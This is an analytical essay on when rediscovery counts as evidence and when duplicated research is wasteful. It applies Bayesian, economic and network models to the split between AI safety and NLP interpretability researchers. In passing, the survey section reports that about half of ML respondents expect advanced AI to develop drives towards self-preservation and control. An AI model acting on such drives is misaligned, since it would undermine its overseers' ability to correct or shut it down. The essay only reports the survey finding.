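AI safety and mainstream machine learning researchers are far less separated than scientists were in 1917 or Soviet and American mathematicians were in 1950. They write in English, post papers on the same preprint servers and move between the same companies and universities. It would be surprising if they had drifted as far apart as those mathematicians did, regardless of how often they cite each other.

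Rediscovery is not rare even when earlier work is easy to access. NASA's scientists could have read the translated Soviet reports, and doctors testing aprotinin in the late 1990s could have looked up the earlier trials. These cases resemble the AI dispute more closely than the wars do, and they support the critics because nothing prevented the later researchers from finding the earlier work. They also suggest that poor reading habits are common in research, not just in AI safety.

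The medical figures can't be used to estimate wasted effort in AI safety. Trials of one drug measure the same outcome, so researchers can tell roughly when another trial became unnecessary. They can't identify such a point for a concept such as superposition, which they may define differently and test on different networks. The harm also differs, because a patient in an unnecessary trial may go without a treatment that works, while a safety researcher who reinvents a concept mostly loses time. That could matter a good deal if the work is urgent, but the harm would then depend on how many months the researcher would have saved, which the medical studies don't measure.

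Defenders of isolation can fairly cite Diaconis's problem as a case where a separate community had developed knowledge that others lacked. To apply this argument to AI safety, they would need to show that separation, rather than the safety motive, led researchers to something new. Iaria and colleagues could partly distinguish the effect of lost contact from that of military aims by leaving out the chemists. This is harder in AI safety, where the people who read less of the older literature may also be those most concerned with dangerous systems. A researcher with the same concerns and a thorough knowledge of machine learning might have run the same experiment, perhaps sooner.

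## When a second discovery is evidence, and when duplicated work pays

The experience of isolated scientists suggests that duplication is common, but it is little help in judging how much a second discovery should raise our confidence in an idea. We can calculate this with probability theory, but only by putting numbers on things that are hard to measure. Economists and philosophers have built related models of when two teams should attempt the same thing, and of whether researchers sometimes do better when they communicate less.

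### How much a second arrival adds

Imagine an idea that has a 0.3 probability of being sound. A team working on the problem would reach it with probability 0.4 if it is sound and 0.1 if it is not. (The numbers are only illustrative.)

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is easiest to apply to odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Here the odds that the idea is sound start at 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. When a team reaches the idea, we multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a team reaching it if it is sound divided by the probability if it is unsound. That ratio is 0.4 / 0.1 = 4, so the odds rise to 1.71, which is a probability of 1.71 / 2.71 = 0.63.

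If another team also reaches the idea, the rule becomes

odds(S | A1, A2) = odds(S) × [P(A1 | S) / P(A1 | not S)] × [P(A2 | A1, S) / P(A2 | A1, not S)]

S means that the idea is sound, and A1 and A2 are the earlier and later teams' arrivals at it. The final fraction is the probability that the later team would reach the idea if it were sound, divided by the probability if it were unsound, given that the earlier team had already reached it. The arrivals are independent in the required sense if, once we know whether the idea is sound, the earlier arrival doesn't change the probability of the later one. A1 then drops out of the final fraction, which is 4 again. The odds that the idea is sound become 6.86, and the probability becomes 0.87.

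Two discoveries can be independent in this sense and still be related. In the example, each team has a 19% chance of reaching the idea overall, so unrelated teams would both reach it 3.6% of the time. These teams both reach it 5.5% of the time, because each is more likely to reach an idea that is sound. That excess is why a coincidence counts as evidence.

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the later team takes the idea from the earlier one, perhaps from a half-remembered talk. If it does, it is certain to reach the idea, whether or not the idea is sound. Overall, the later team reaches a sound idea with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 and an unsound one with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. The ratio of these probabilities falls from 4 to 1.27, and the probability that the idea is sound, given that both teams reached it, is only 0.69.

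That is less than halfway from 0.63 to 0.87, even with a 50% chance of copying beforehand, because a match is itself a sign of copying. Independent teams usually miss the idea and copiers always have it, so the match raises the chance that the later team copied from 50% to about 78%. Someone who still puts that chance at 50% after reading both papers and comparing their dates and references should arrive at 0.75 instead.

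Two teams can also fail to be independent when neither has heard of the other, because both may follow the same fashion. In an extreme case, each team would still arrive at sound ideas separately but would adopt unsound ones only when they were in fashion. If one unsound idea in ten comes into fashion and every team then adopts it, the first arrival raises the probability that the idea is sound to 0.63, as before. The second arrival lowers it to 0.41, because the later team had only a 0.4 chance of arriving at the idea if it was sound but was certain to adopt it if it was unsound and in fashion.

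Real fashions are less uniform than that, but the example shows where to look for independence. According to *Evidential Diversity and the Negation of H* (2016), varied evidence is valuable because it would fit together less well if the hypothesis, H, were false. The question for a disputed rediscovery is why both groups would have had the idea if it were wrong.

### Having the same concept and getting the same result

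The likelihood ratio matters more than the number of discoverers. If teams would reach an idea with probability 0.4 whether or not it was sound, an idea with a 0.3 probability of being sound would still have that probability after ten independent discoveries. Concepts are especially likely to be rediscovered regardless of soundness, because people often adopt them for being simple or easy to work with.

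*Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025) reviews linear pooling, a model of how beliefs spread in which people repeatedly replace their opinion with an average of their neighbours' opinions. Researchers have invented it several times, notably in 1956, 1974 and 1981. They have reinvented a similar model, in which people adopt the majority view among their neighbours, too many times for Zollman to count. This reinvention is weak evidence that people really behave that way. Averaging is an obvious thing for a mathematically trained person to try, which is probably enough to explain its popularity. Two experiments confirmed that a group's estimates lean towards the initial guesses of its best-connected members, as linear pooling predicts, but the results of another, which compared two networks, did not fit the model.

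An experimental result is different because it could have been negative. Suppose an experiment would give a positive result 80% of the time if the idea were sound and 5% of the time if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 16, so one positive result raises the probability that the idea is sound from 0.3 to 0.87, as much as two independent arrivals at the concept did. A second positive result, from another team with separate sources of error, would raise it to 0.99.

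Much of that gain disappears if the teams' experiments share a flaw. For example, if both use the same mislabelled data, a false positive in the first experiment makes one in the second very likely. Repeating the work may still reveal a programming mistake or a lucky run, but it can't reveal the bad labels. Two groups that used the same test sentences to look for the same feature in a neural network would have this problem even if they knew nothing of each other.

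### Robustness and the value of varied evidence

Scientists have long tried to avoid shared flaws by approaching a question in several ways. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, compares this to triangulation. The paper opens with a remark by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who wanted reasoning to resemble a cable of many slender fibres rather than a chain that fails at its weakest link. Several approaches make a conclusion more reliable only if they don't all fail for the same reason.

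*The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) applied the idea to mathematical models. Every such model contains false simplifications, so it is hard to tell whether a conclusion comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins proposed analysing a problem with several models that share one biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they all lead to the same conclusion, he called it a robust theorem.

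One of his robust theorems was that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions. He derived it from one model with two separate environments and another with a continuous range. In both, he ignored genetics and looked for the best-adapted population, so he added a model of a single gene with two variants, which supported the same conclusion.

Levins also gave an example of agreement that means much less. In the usual equation for a growing population,

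dx/dt = rx(K − x) / K

x is the size of the population, r is its natural rate of growth and K is the number the environment can support. One can derive from this equation that faster-growing species have smaller average populations. Another biologist had reached the same conclusion with a system of many predators and prey that had no K at all, which looks like independent support. But Levins traced both results to the same feature. A high r made populations recover faster after a fall, but it also made them crash faster when they grew too large, and nobody had intended r to mean that. If predators from outside remove a fixed share p of the population, so that one subtracts px from the right-hand side, the population settles at K(1 − p/r), which is larger for fast growers. Two derivations had agreed because they shared a mistake that was hard to see in either.

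Bovens and Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* that more varied evidence doesn't always confirm a hypothesis more strongly, contrary to what philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis. In their model, a scientist tests a hypothesis with an instrument that is reliable with probability r. A reliable instrument always reports correctly, while an unreliable one gives a positive report with probability a, whether or not the hypothesis is true. After one positive report, the scientist can get another from either the same instrument or a separate one of the same quality.

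The separate instrument is the better choice when

1 − 2(1 − a)(1 − r) > 0

and the same instrument is better when the left-hand side is negative. For example, let the hypothesis have a prior probability of 0.3, let the instrument test it directly, and let both r and a be 0.2. Two positive reports from one instrument have a probability of r + (1 − r)a² = 0.232 if the hypothesis is true and (1 − r)a² = 0.032 if it is false. This is a ratio of 7.25, which raises the probability to 0.76. With two instruments, the probabilities are 0.36² and 0.16², the ratio is 5.06, and the probability reaches only 0.68.

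The varied evidence does worse because an unreliable instrument rarely gives a positive report. When one instrument gives two in a row, the scientist has good reason to think that it works. One positive report from each of two instruments is weaker evidence that either works. If r is 0.8 and a is 0.5, the scientist already trusts the instruments, and two positive reports raise the probability of the hypothesis to 0.97 if they come from different instruments, compared with 0.88 if they come from the same one.

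In a variation, the scientist uses one instrument to check two different consequences of the hypothesis. A second positive report can then reduce confidence in the hypothesis if the scientist has little trust in the instrument and suspects that it gives a positive report whatever it checks. If r is 0.2, a is 0.9, and each consequence occurs with probability 0.3 under the hypothesis and 0.1 otherwise, the first report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.300 to 0.311 and the second lowers it slightly, to 0.305.

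These results depend on what it means for a source to be unreliable. Bovens and Hartmann treat an unreliable instrument as a randomiser, which gives results as if by tossing a coin. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, treats it as having a systematic bias. Under that assumption the thesis holds again, because an instrument with a fixed bias would repeat its first result. In the first example, using it again would leave the probability at 0.49, whereas a separate instrument would still raise it to 0.68. But Bovens and Hartmann had compared only full independence with full dependence. Claveau also allowed for partial independence and found that more independence does not always bring stronger confirmation.

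Research communities seem more like biased instruments than random ones, because their members share methods and expectations and so tend to repeat the same mistakes. A finding from outside the community should therefore usually count for more than another from inside it. However, *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) points out that an unreliable source in either model gives no relevant information. That description is too harsh for most research groups, including mediocre ones.

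### The matches that people notice

People who notice that two groups had the same idea usually haven't kept track of the groups that considered the problem and came up with something else. This can make a coincidence look far more impressive than it is.

Suppose that, after the first team in the original example reached its idea, ten other teams independently considered the same problem. The chance that at least one of them would reach the idea is 99% if it is sound and 65% if it is unsound. Someone who hears only that there was a match should therefore raise the probability that the idea is sound from 0.63 to 0.72, not 0.87. If that person then learns that exactly one of the ten teams matched, the probability falls to 0.15, because the nine failures are much stronger evidence than the one success.

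Researchers who never looked at the problem don't count as failures, and it is often impossible to know who did. Even so, the calculation shows why it is a mistake to collect examples of convergence and treat each as though somebody had chosen the two groups in advance. Researchers in a field as large as machine learning have tried so many ideas that a patient reader could probably find a rough precedent for almost anything.

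### When to pay for two attempts

Another reason to have two teams work on an unsolved problem is that one of them may fail. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) considered when the US Air Force should pay for several attempts at the same goal. He thought this made most sense when the air force wanted a large technical advance, did not know which approach was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system. He also stressed how quickly the uncertainty can be reduced. If early work is likely to show which approach is best, a funder can start several and drop all but the best before the expensive stage.

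Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, made the same point about research in general: "parallelism need not imply waste". If a team has a 0.3 chance of success, adding an independent team raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 0.30 to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. If the teams use such similar methods that half the time they succeed or fail together, the chance is only 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.51 = 0.405. In general, a second team with the same chance of success p adds

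(1 − ρ) p (1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. This is zero when the teams are certain to succeed or fail together. It can also be larger than in the independent case, because ρ can be negative. Dasgupta and Maskin note that a problem in basic research may have only one right approach, which nobody can identify beforehand. If there are two candidates and exactly one of them works, two teams that divide the candidates between them are sure to succeed.

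An extra team that costs 15% of the value of a solution is worth employing if it adds 0.21 to the chance of success, but not if it adds 0.105.

Dasgupta and Maskin argue that competition leads researchers to choose projects that are too similar. Society benefits from the better of two results, whoever produces it, but researchers care a great deal about who does. For example, a new team might choose between its rival's method, which gives each team a 0.3 chance of success with a correlation of 0.5 between their results, and an unrelated method with only a 0.2 chance. Society should prefer the unrelated method, since the chance of at least one success would be 0.44 rather than 0.405. But if a sole winner gets the whole prize and two successful teams share it equally, the new team can expect 0.2025 of the prize from its rival's method and 0.17 from the unrelated one, so it will choose its rival's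 method. The unrelated method would help society mainly when the rival failed, and it would leave the rival as the sole winner more often.

The size of this effect depends on how much worse it is to come second. Dasgupta and Maskin assumed that the winner takes everything, or at least a disproportionate share, and thought this was roughly true of science. The structural biologists in Hill and Stein's study lost only about 20% of their citations when another team published first, so the pressure to crowd together may be weaker than the model implies. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* uses a different model and reaches a conclusion similar to Dasgupta and Maskin's, that uncertainty justifies some duplication but competition may produce too much of it.

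The number of known multiple discoveries does not show how much work is duplicated. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that historians seldom record the teams that tried and failed. If two independent teams each have a 30% chance of success, both will succeed only 9% of the time, but they will duplicate each other's effort every time.

The economic case for parallel research applies only while the outcome is unknown. Once one team has published a result, a second team can no longer insure against the first team's failure. In this model, a repeated discovery has no value to society, although Dasgupta and Maskin say in a footnote that independent confirmation is "a different matter altogether". Another exception is Merton's point that a finding with several discoverers is harder to overlook. The economic case therefore supports simultaneous discovery much better than late rediscovery. A safety researcher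 who unknowingly repeats a ten-year-old experiment may confirm its result, but the repetition can't be justified as a second attempt at an unsolved problem.

### When researchers may do better with less contact

Defenders of a separate community might reply that it is useful because its members don't hear everybody else's opinion. The best-known argument of this kind is in Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*. He imagines four medical researchers who know how well an old treatment works but disagree about a new one. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each researcher works with the treatment they favour, so only two test the new one.

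The new treatment is better, but both tests come out slightly against it. Each such result has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so two of them would occur 16% of the time when it is better. If all four researchers hear about both tests, they multiply their odds by (0.4 / 0.6)² = 0.44. The most optimistic researcher's probability that the treatment is better drops from 0.66 to 0.46, and nobody tries it again. If she had known only her own result, she would have stayed at about 0.56 and run another test, which might have corrected the error.

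Zollman then simulated groups of different sizes with a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Each simulated researcher starts with a random belief, tries the option that seems better, and uses Bayes's rule to update on the results of that trial and those of their direct contacts. A group fails if everyone gives up on the new option, because no one is then producing more information about it. It succeeds when everyone is at least 99.99% sure that the new option is better.

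He compared three patterns of contact. In a cycle, the researchers form a ring and hear only from the person on either side. A wheel is a ring with one member who is in contact with everybody. In a complete network, everybody hears from everybody. In 10,000 runs for each size, the cycle found the better option most often and the complete network least often. Unlucky results reached everybody in the complete network at once, whereas in the cycle a few researchers usually kept testing. But good results also spread slowly around the cycle, so its researchers took much longer to reach the right answer.

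Zollman found the same trade-off when he tested every possible network of up to six researchers. Of the five most reliable networks of six, four had so few links that removing any one would have split the group in two. Researchers in these networks heard results only from their direct contacts, but a chain of contacts still connected everyone. Zollman recommends limiting information only if the group stays connected, and his model does not support having two communities that never read each other's work.

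*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) examined how far the result depends on the numbers Zollman chose. His old option succeeded 50% of the time and his new one 50.1%, so they were extremely hard to tell apart. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage over the complete network shrank to less than two percentage points when the new option's success rate was 51%, and disappeared at 52.5% and above.

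Larger groups also had little to gain from reduced contact. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better option in 99.12% of runs and the cycle found it in every run, but the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network. Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that reduced contact helps only when learning is hard because the group is small, each batch of data is small, or the options are nearly equal, and that otherwise it just slows everyone down.

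They never found the complete network to be more reliable than the cycle in these simulations, so their reply narrows Zollman's claim without reversing it. Other assumptions can reverse it. More contact can improve the group's performance when researchers regularly try the option they think is worse, as they do in a later model that Zollman built with Erich Kummerfeld. More contact also helps when some members are biased and only want to persuade the others.

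The disagreement is partly about how much weight to give a result that depends on particular settings. Rosenstock and colleagues side with Levins and Wimsatt, who think that agreement between different models supports a conclusion. Some philosophers, including Nancy Cartwright, deny that it can. Whichever view is right, nobody knows which of these simulated groups, if any, resembles a real research community, so an effect that occurs only in a small range of conditions is a weak reason to recommend isolation.

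In his 2025 review, Zollman agrees that diversity is valuable mainly for hard problems and warns that some ways of preserving it can split a community into hostile camps. Experiments with human volunteers offer some support for limited contact. In one that Stafford describes in *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)*, people who constantly saw each other's answers explored too little and so found the best solutions less often. People who saw them only every third round explored more on their own and could still copy a good solution when someone found it. A newer model, in *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), suggests that the best network also depends on whether people copy their contacts or collaborate with them. Groups whose members only copied the best performer often did worse than people working alone, but members who collaborated could find solutions that none of them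 would have reached alone.

Researchers can also preserve diversity without keeping anyone ignorant. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest persisting with unpromising theories for longer, or demanding more data before abandoning one. But such stubbornness has risks. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2009), Zollman found that either limited information or extreme initial beliefs could maintain a useful division of labour, but that groups with both never came to agree. This is worrying for any community that reads few outsiders and is unusually sure of its own approach.

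The strongest case for a separate AI safety community is one where mainstream researchers tried a method, got disappointing results and dropped it too soon. Safety researchers who didn't know about those results might try the method again and find that it works. But researchers who had read about the failure could also try again, and they would know what had gone wrong.

### What to ask about a particular case

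To apply these models to a real rediscovery, we need to know how independent the two discoveries were. Dates and reference lists can reveal direct copying, but shared teachers, data and software are harder to detect. It would also help to know who else had considered the problem, since in the earlier example, nine teams that reached a different conclusion outweighed one match.

What the later group repeated also matters. Arriving at a known concept may provide almost no evidence, even if the group had never heard of it. Repeating an experiment on new data can provide a good deal, and so can running a new test that follows from an old concept.

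Whether duplicated work is wasteful depends on what the researchers would otherwise have done. Suppose one team has a 0.3 chance of solving a problem, and a second team could either attempt the same problem independently or work on a different unsolved one, with a 0.3 chance of success on either. A second attempt at the first problem raises the chance that it is solved by 0.21, so it is the better choice only if that problem is at least 1.43 times as valuable as the other. If the two teams' chances of success had a correlation of 0.5, it would have to be 2.86 times as valuable. If the solution was already in print, a second attempt would add nothing to the chance of solving the problem, and the researchers would need to justify the time by what they confirmed, corrected or learned.

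## How much AI safety and machine learning researchers read and cite each other

How far a rediscovery in AI safety counts as confirmation depends partly on what each community had read of the other's work. The best-documented case is research on language models. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) recounts how two groups came to study these models side by side. Saphra and Wiegreffe had both worked in the older group, academic natural language processing, before the newer one arrived, so this is one side's history, though it is fairly generous to the newer group.

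### Two groups with the same subject

Researchers in natural language processing began looking for grammar inside neural networks around 2016. They trained probes, studied individual units, and sometimes altered a unit to check that it affected the output. In 2018 they held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which immediately became one of the most popular workshops at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body. Two years later the ACL gave interpretability its own track at the main conference.

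Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for a series of articles on image models that researchers at OpenAI began publishing in March 2020. At the time, most attempts to explain an image classifier used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected its answer. Critics were finding faults in these maps, and Olah wanted a name that would distinguish his work on circuits from them. Saphra and Wiegreffe consider the approach new and important in computer vision. But in 2021, members of the project who had moved to Anthropic turned to language models, where natural language researchers were already pursuing similar aims with similar methods.

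The term "mechanistic interpretability" soon lost its precise meaning. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four senses. The strictest covers only explanations that trace causes inside a network. The other three cover any study of a network's internals, anything that members of the new community write, and interpretability research in general. Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the community, wrote in a 2022 guide that the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. He classed activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another, as mechanistic, but not ROME, a model-editing method that uses activation patching.

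Many of the newcomers had no background in language processing, and some had none in machine learning. They had joined the field because of arguments that language models might endanger humanity. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their work on forums, on chat servers and at invitation-only workshops, and some opposed formal publication because it might help others build dangerous systems. Many natural language researchers didn't know that this community existed. The newcomers may have taken the academics' absence from the forums as a lack of interest. Popular tutorials often covered only work from 2021 or 2022 onward, so a student could finish one without learning of anything from the first years of BlackboxNLP.

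### The complaints about reinvention

When the newcomers started publishing at conferences, natural language researchers complained on social media. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote in 2023 that a paper on reading and controlling a model's internal representations had ignored about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yoav Artzi suspected that a reported ability of language models was not new, because it reminded him of an example from a 2014 paper. Tim Davidson found it exciting and worrying to watch the newcomers rediscover results about manifolds.

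Saphra and Wiegreffe chose these short posts to illustrate a conflict, so they can't show how often reinvention happened. Some are also friendlier than "complaint" suggests. Belinkov, for example, called the paper he was criticizing important. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, co-wrote that paper, but he has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided", according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. A safety researcher could evidently overlook the older literature without sharing the new community's enthusiasm.

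Saphra and Wiegreffe give examples that are easier to check. Nanda credited activation patching to the 2022 paper on ROME, although two teams had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. Anthropic's promising results with sparse autoencoders in 2023 prompted a lot of further work, although natural language researchers had been publishing on sparse representations since at least 2018. The newcomers' probes were also open to objections dating from around 2018, when researchers found that badly designed probes could seem to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones.

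The harm varies by case. Citing the wrong source for activation patching deprives someone of credit, but it doesn't necessarily mean that anyone repeated an experiment. A researcher who missed the warning about probes could have spent months on a meaningless result.

Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the newcomers with real advances. Earlier researchers had described regular patterns in single attention heads, the parts of a language model that select which earlier words to use. Researchers at Anthropic showed how heads work together. If a text reads A B A B A, one head looks for an earlier A and another attends to what came after it, so the model can predict that B comes next. The newcomers who studied attention also tested more often whether the patterns they saw caused the model's behaviour. Newcomers in general brought a lot of money and enthusiasm to a subject that had struggled to find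 an audience.

Funding partly explains why many natural language researchers have adopted the name "mechanistic interpretability". As Saphra and Wiegreffe put it, "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients." Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, had given millions for this research. A professor at Cornell Tech observed that people who had not yet started a doctorate were the most excited about it. An academic who now calls a probe "mechanistic" may therefore have changed only the description on a grant application, so the label is poor evidence of where the method came from.

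### What researchers have measured

Counting how often each community's papers cite the other's would measure the separation most directly. Saphra did a similar count, but only for mainstream researchers. Among papers at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), over three times as many cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference. Some of that difference must reflect how many of the papers were about images, but it still suggests that machine learning researchers were themselves neglecting work on language. Newcomers who learned the subject from them may have picked up the habit.

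Larger studies have measured topics, co-authorship and familiarity with terms instead. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. They found the papers by searching two databases in November 2023 and following up references from 11 influential papers. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, such as how to train a classifier when some labels are wrong. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is much broader than concern about human extinction and continues older traditions of safety engineering.

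The review's search terms included "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", so they were bound to pick up a lot of ordinary machine learning papers. The review also left out the forums, as it acknowledges. It is a good guide to which safety problems mainstream researchers study, but it can't show whether the community that worries about extinction reads their papers.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied collaboration between AI safety and AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as discrimination. They used keyword lists and then a language model to select 6,442 of 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then built a network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of the selected papers, linking any two who had worked together. About 83% of collaborations were within one field.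 Five or fewer links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the researchers assigned the field labels at random.

The divide is real but smaller than it appears from the headline figure. In this network, 51% of authors fell in a mixed category because their papers used terms from both lists, which does not fit well with two closed communities. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the top 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest routes between the fields. The figure was still 86.4% with random labels, so most of this concentration arises because a few people have very many co-authors.

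Every safety author in this network had published at a mainstream conference or one of three specialised ones, so the study doesn't cover people who write only for forums. Co-authorship is also a poor measure of reading, because a researcher can know a literature well without working with the people who wrote it. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citations because citations are a noisy sign of influence, which is a reasonable choice for studying collaboration.

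Direct questions about knowledge avoid that problem. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at a major machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. He asked how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning. The percentages below are for people who had never heard of a term or had only heard of it. (Everybody knew the eighth term, "machine learning algorithms".)

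| Term | Meaning | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | supervising systems more capable than their supervisors | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as survival | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 80% |
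| Logistic regression | a simple method of predicting yes-or-no outcomes | 2% | 0% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | a way to represent which variables depend directly on each other | 41% | 44% |

Academics knew much less about the safety terms, but 44% of them were also unfamiliar with Markov random fields, which machine learning textbooks cover. Not knowing a specialised term is common even within a field. People can also hold an idea without knowing its name. Although 63% of respondents knew little or nothing of "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. (The abstract says that only 21% had heard of the term, but 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well.)

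Field reports that safety researchers knew the machine learning terms slightly less well than the other groups did, but safety researchers were only 9.3% of the sample, which is ten people at most. Most of them came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. The percentages he gives for the four occupations fit a total of 86 answers better than 111, so there may have been only eight safety researchers. He also didn't ask about superposition, probes or any other term from the disputes over interpretability.

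Counting citations from a large database would miss a good part of both communities' work. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched one such database and found 960 works from 2024 for "interpretable machine learning", but only 23 for "mechanistic interpretability" combined with "machine learning". Many researchers who do this kind of work don't use the newer term, and the database doesn't list the blogs and forums where much of the rest appeared.

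### Why researchers keep to their own venues

Safety researchers who avoid conferences often say that conferences are too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they can't spend time writing. Peer review also has a poor reputation. Overworked referees have been handing papers to ChatGPT, a practice ICML has condemned.

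In a 2023 forum post, David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, listed more mundane reasons that safety researchers outside universities had given him for not writing machine learning papers: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write one, and they were busy and nobody wanted to. Researchers at companies may also need permission to publish. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff combed through drafts, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start.

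Nearly all of these are reasons not to publish at conferences. They don't explain why someone wouldn't read the papers, which are usually free online well before the conference. The belief that all the useful people are already colleagues comes closest to explaining that, since anyone who holds it has little reason to look further. Avoiding conferences also affects reading indirectly, because a referee might have pointed out the earlier work.

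Academics had their own reasons for ignoring the forums. Krueger says most of them considered alignment "very fringe" until recently, and Saphra compares their attitude to suspicion of someone trying to recruit you to a religion. Krueger has also written that some claims on LessWrong, the forum where many safety researchers publish, convinced established academics that its users were ignorant and very sure of themselves. To join the more selective Alignment Forum, an academic would have to earn the trust of existing members, and the moderators do not consider professional work on alignment sufficient. In the other direction, the ACL's rules on preprints discouraged safety researchers from submitting papers until the association changed them.

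### Contact between the communities

Some safety researchers surveyed the older literature carefully. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five ways a learning system could cause accidents and reviewed earlier machine learning research on each. Most of that research concerned dangerous exploration by learning agents and inputs that differ from the training data, so the paper gave those two problems the most space.

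One remedy they discussed applies when a system learns from inputs with one distribution, p₀, but meets another, p*, in use. It gives each training example x a weight of

p*(x) / p₀(x)

For instance, if night-time photographs make up 10% of the training set but 30% of what the system will see, each of them counts three times. The method assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same. Amodei and colleagues objected that this assumption is dangerous because nobody can test it, so the system could go wrong without warning. Their interest in safety led them to emphasise this weakness of a known method.

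Earlier researchers had rewarded agents for increasing their empowerment, which is roughly the amount of control that an agent's actions give it over its surroundings. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising it instead, so that a cleaning robot would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. They explained that this would not quite work because empowerment measures how precise the control is rather than how much harm it could do. For example, a button that cuts off power to a million homes counts as only one bit.

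The paper shows that these researchers read mainstream work, but not how many mainstream researchers read theirs. Since Olah was in the first group, the later split over language models began with people who already knew machine learning. It probably came from the move from images to language, because many machine learning researchers did not follow the literature on language.

The two groups have met more often in recent years. BlackboxNLP held a panel on the divide in 2023, and mechanistic interpretability workshops often invite natural language researchers to speak. The 2025 paper on open problems by Sharkey and colleagues has authors from both backgrounds. So does the survey in *Understanding AI from the Inside* by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), who include Saphra. The survey traces sparse autoencoders to 1990s research on sparse coding. It also likens the current search for circuits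 to 1992 work that described recurrent networks, an older design for handling sequences, as simple machines with a fixed set of states.

Barez and colleagues think that scattered communities have increasingly come together under the name "mechanistic interpretability". Kowalska and Kwaśnicka claim that the clash led to a productive dialogue, but they give no example. The reference list of an ordinary experimental paper would be a better test of contact than that of a survey, because survey authors set out to cite widely. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that, as of 2024, the newcomers had begun to submit work to general machine learning conferences but not to the specialised tracks on language.

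More contact between the two communities should reduce duplication, but it also makes their later agreement weaker as independent confirmation. Someone who learned the subject in 2022 from a forum and a tutorial could easily have reached an old idea without having seen it, but this is less plausible for a researcher in 2026. Even in 2022 the two groups were only partly independent, because they studied the same kinds of network and often both assumed that concepts correspond to directions in activation space.

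### Who loses when credit is lost

A reference shows readers where an idea came from and gives its author recognition. Merton, in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, argues that promotion, access to equipment and income from scientific work depend on this recognition. The Matthew effect is his term for the tendency of famous scientists to receive too much credit, and unknown ones too little, for work of similar value. Independent discoveries of the same idea are a good place to look for this effect because the contributions are very similar.

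Some of Merton's evidence came from Nobel laureates, who told Harriet Zuckerman in interviews that the better-known author usually got the credit. They had benefited from this themselves, so they had little reason to exaggerate it. Merton later admitted that his original paper on the effect relied so heavily on these interviews that Zuckerman should have been its co-author.

In another case, the biologists Richard Lewontin and John Hubby published two joint papers back to back in the same issue of a journal. Later authors cited the paper describing the method about 310 times and the paper containing the results about 525 times. Lewontin and Hubby attributed the difference to Lewontin's greater reputation among the population geneticists who read the papers, not to the order of the authors' names, but the papers' different content may also explain some of it.

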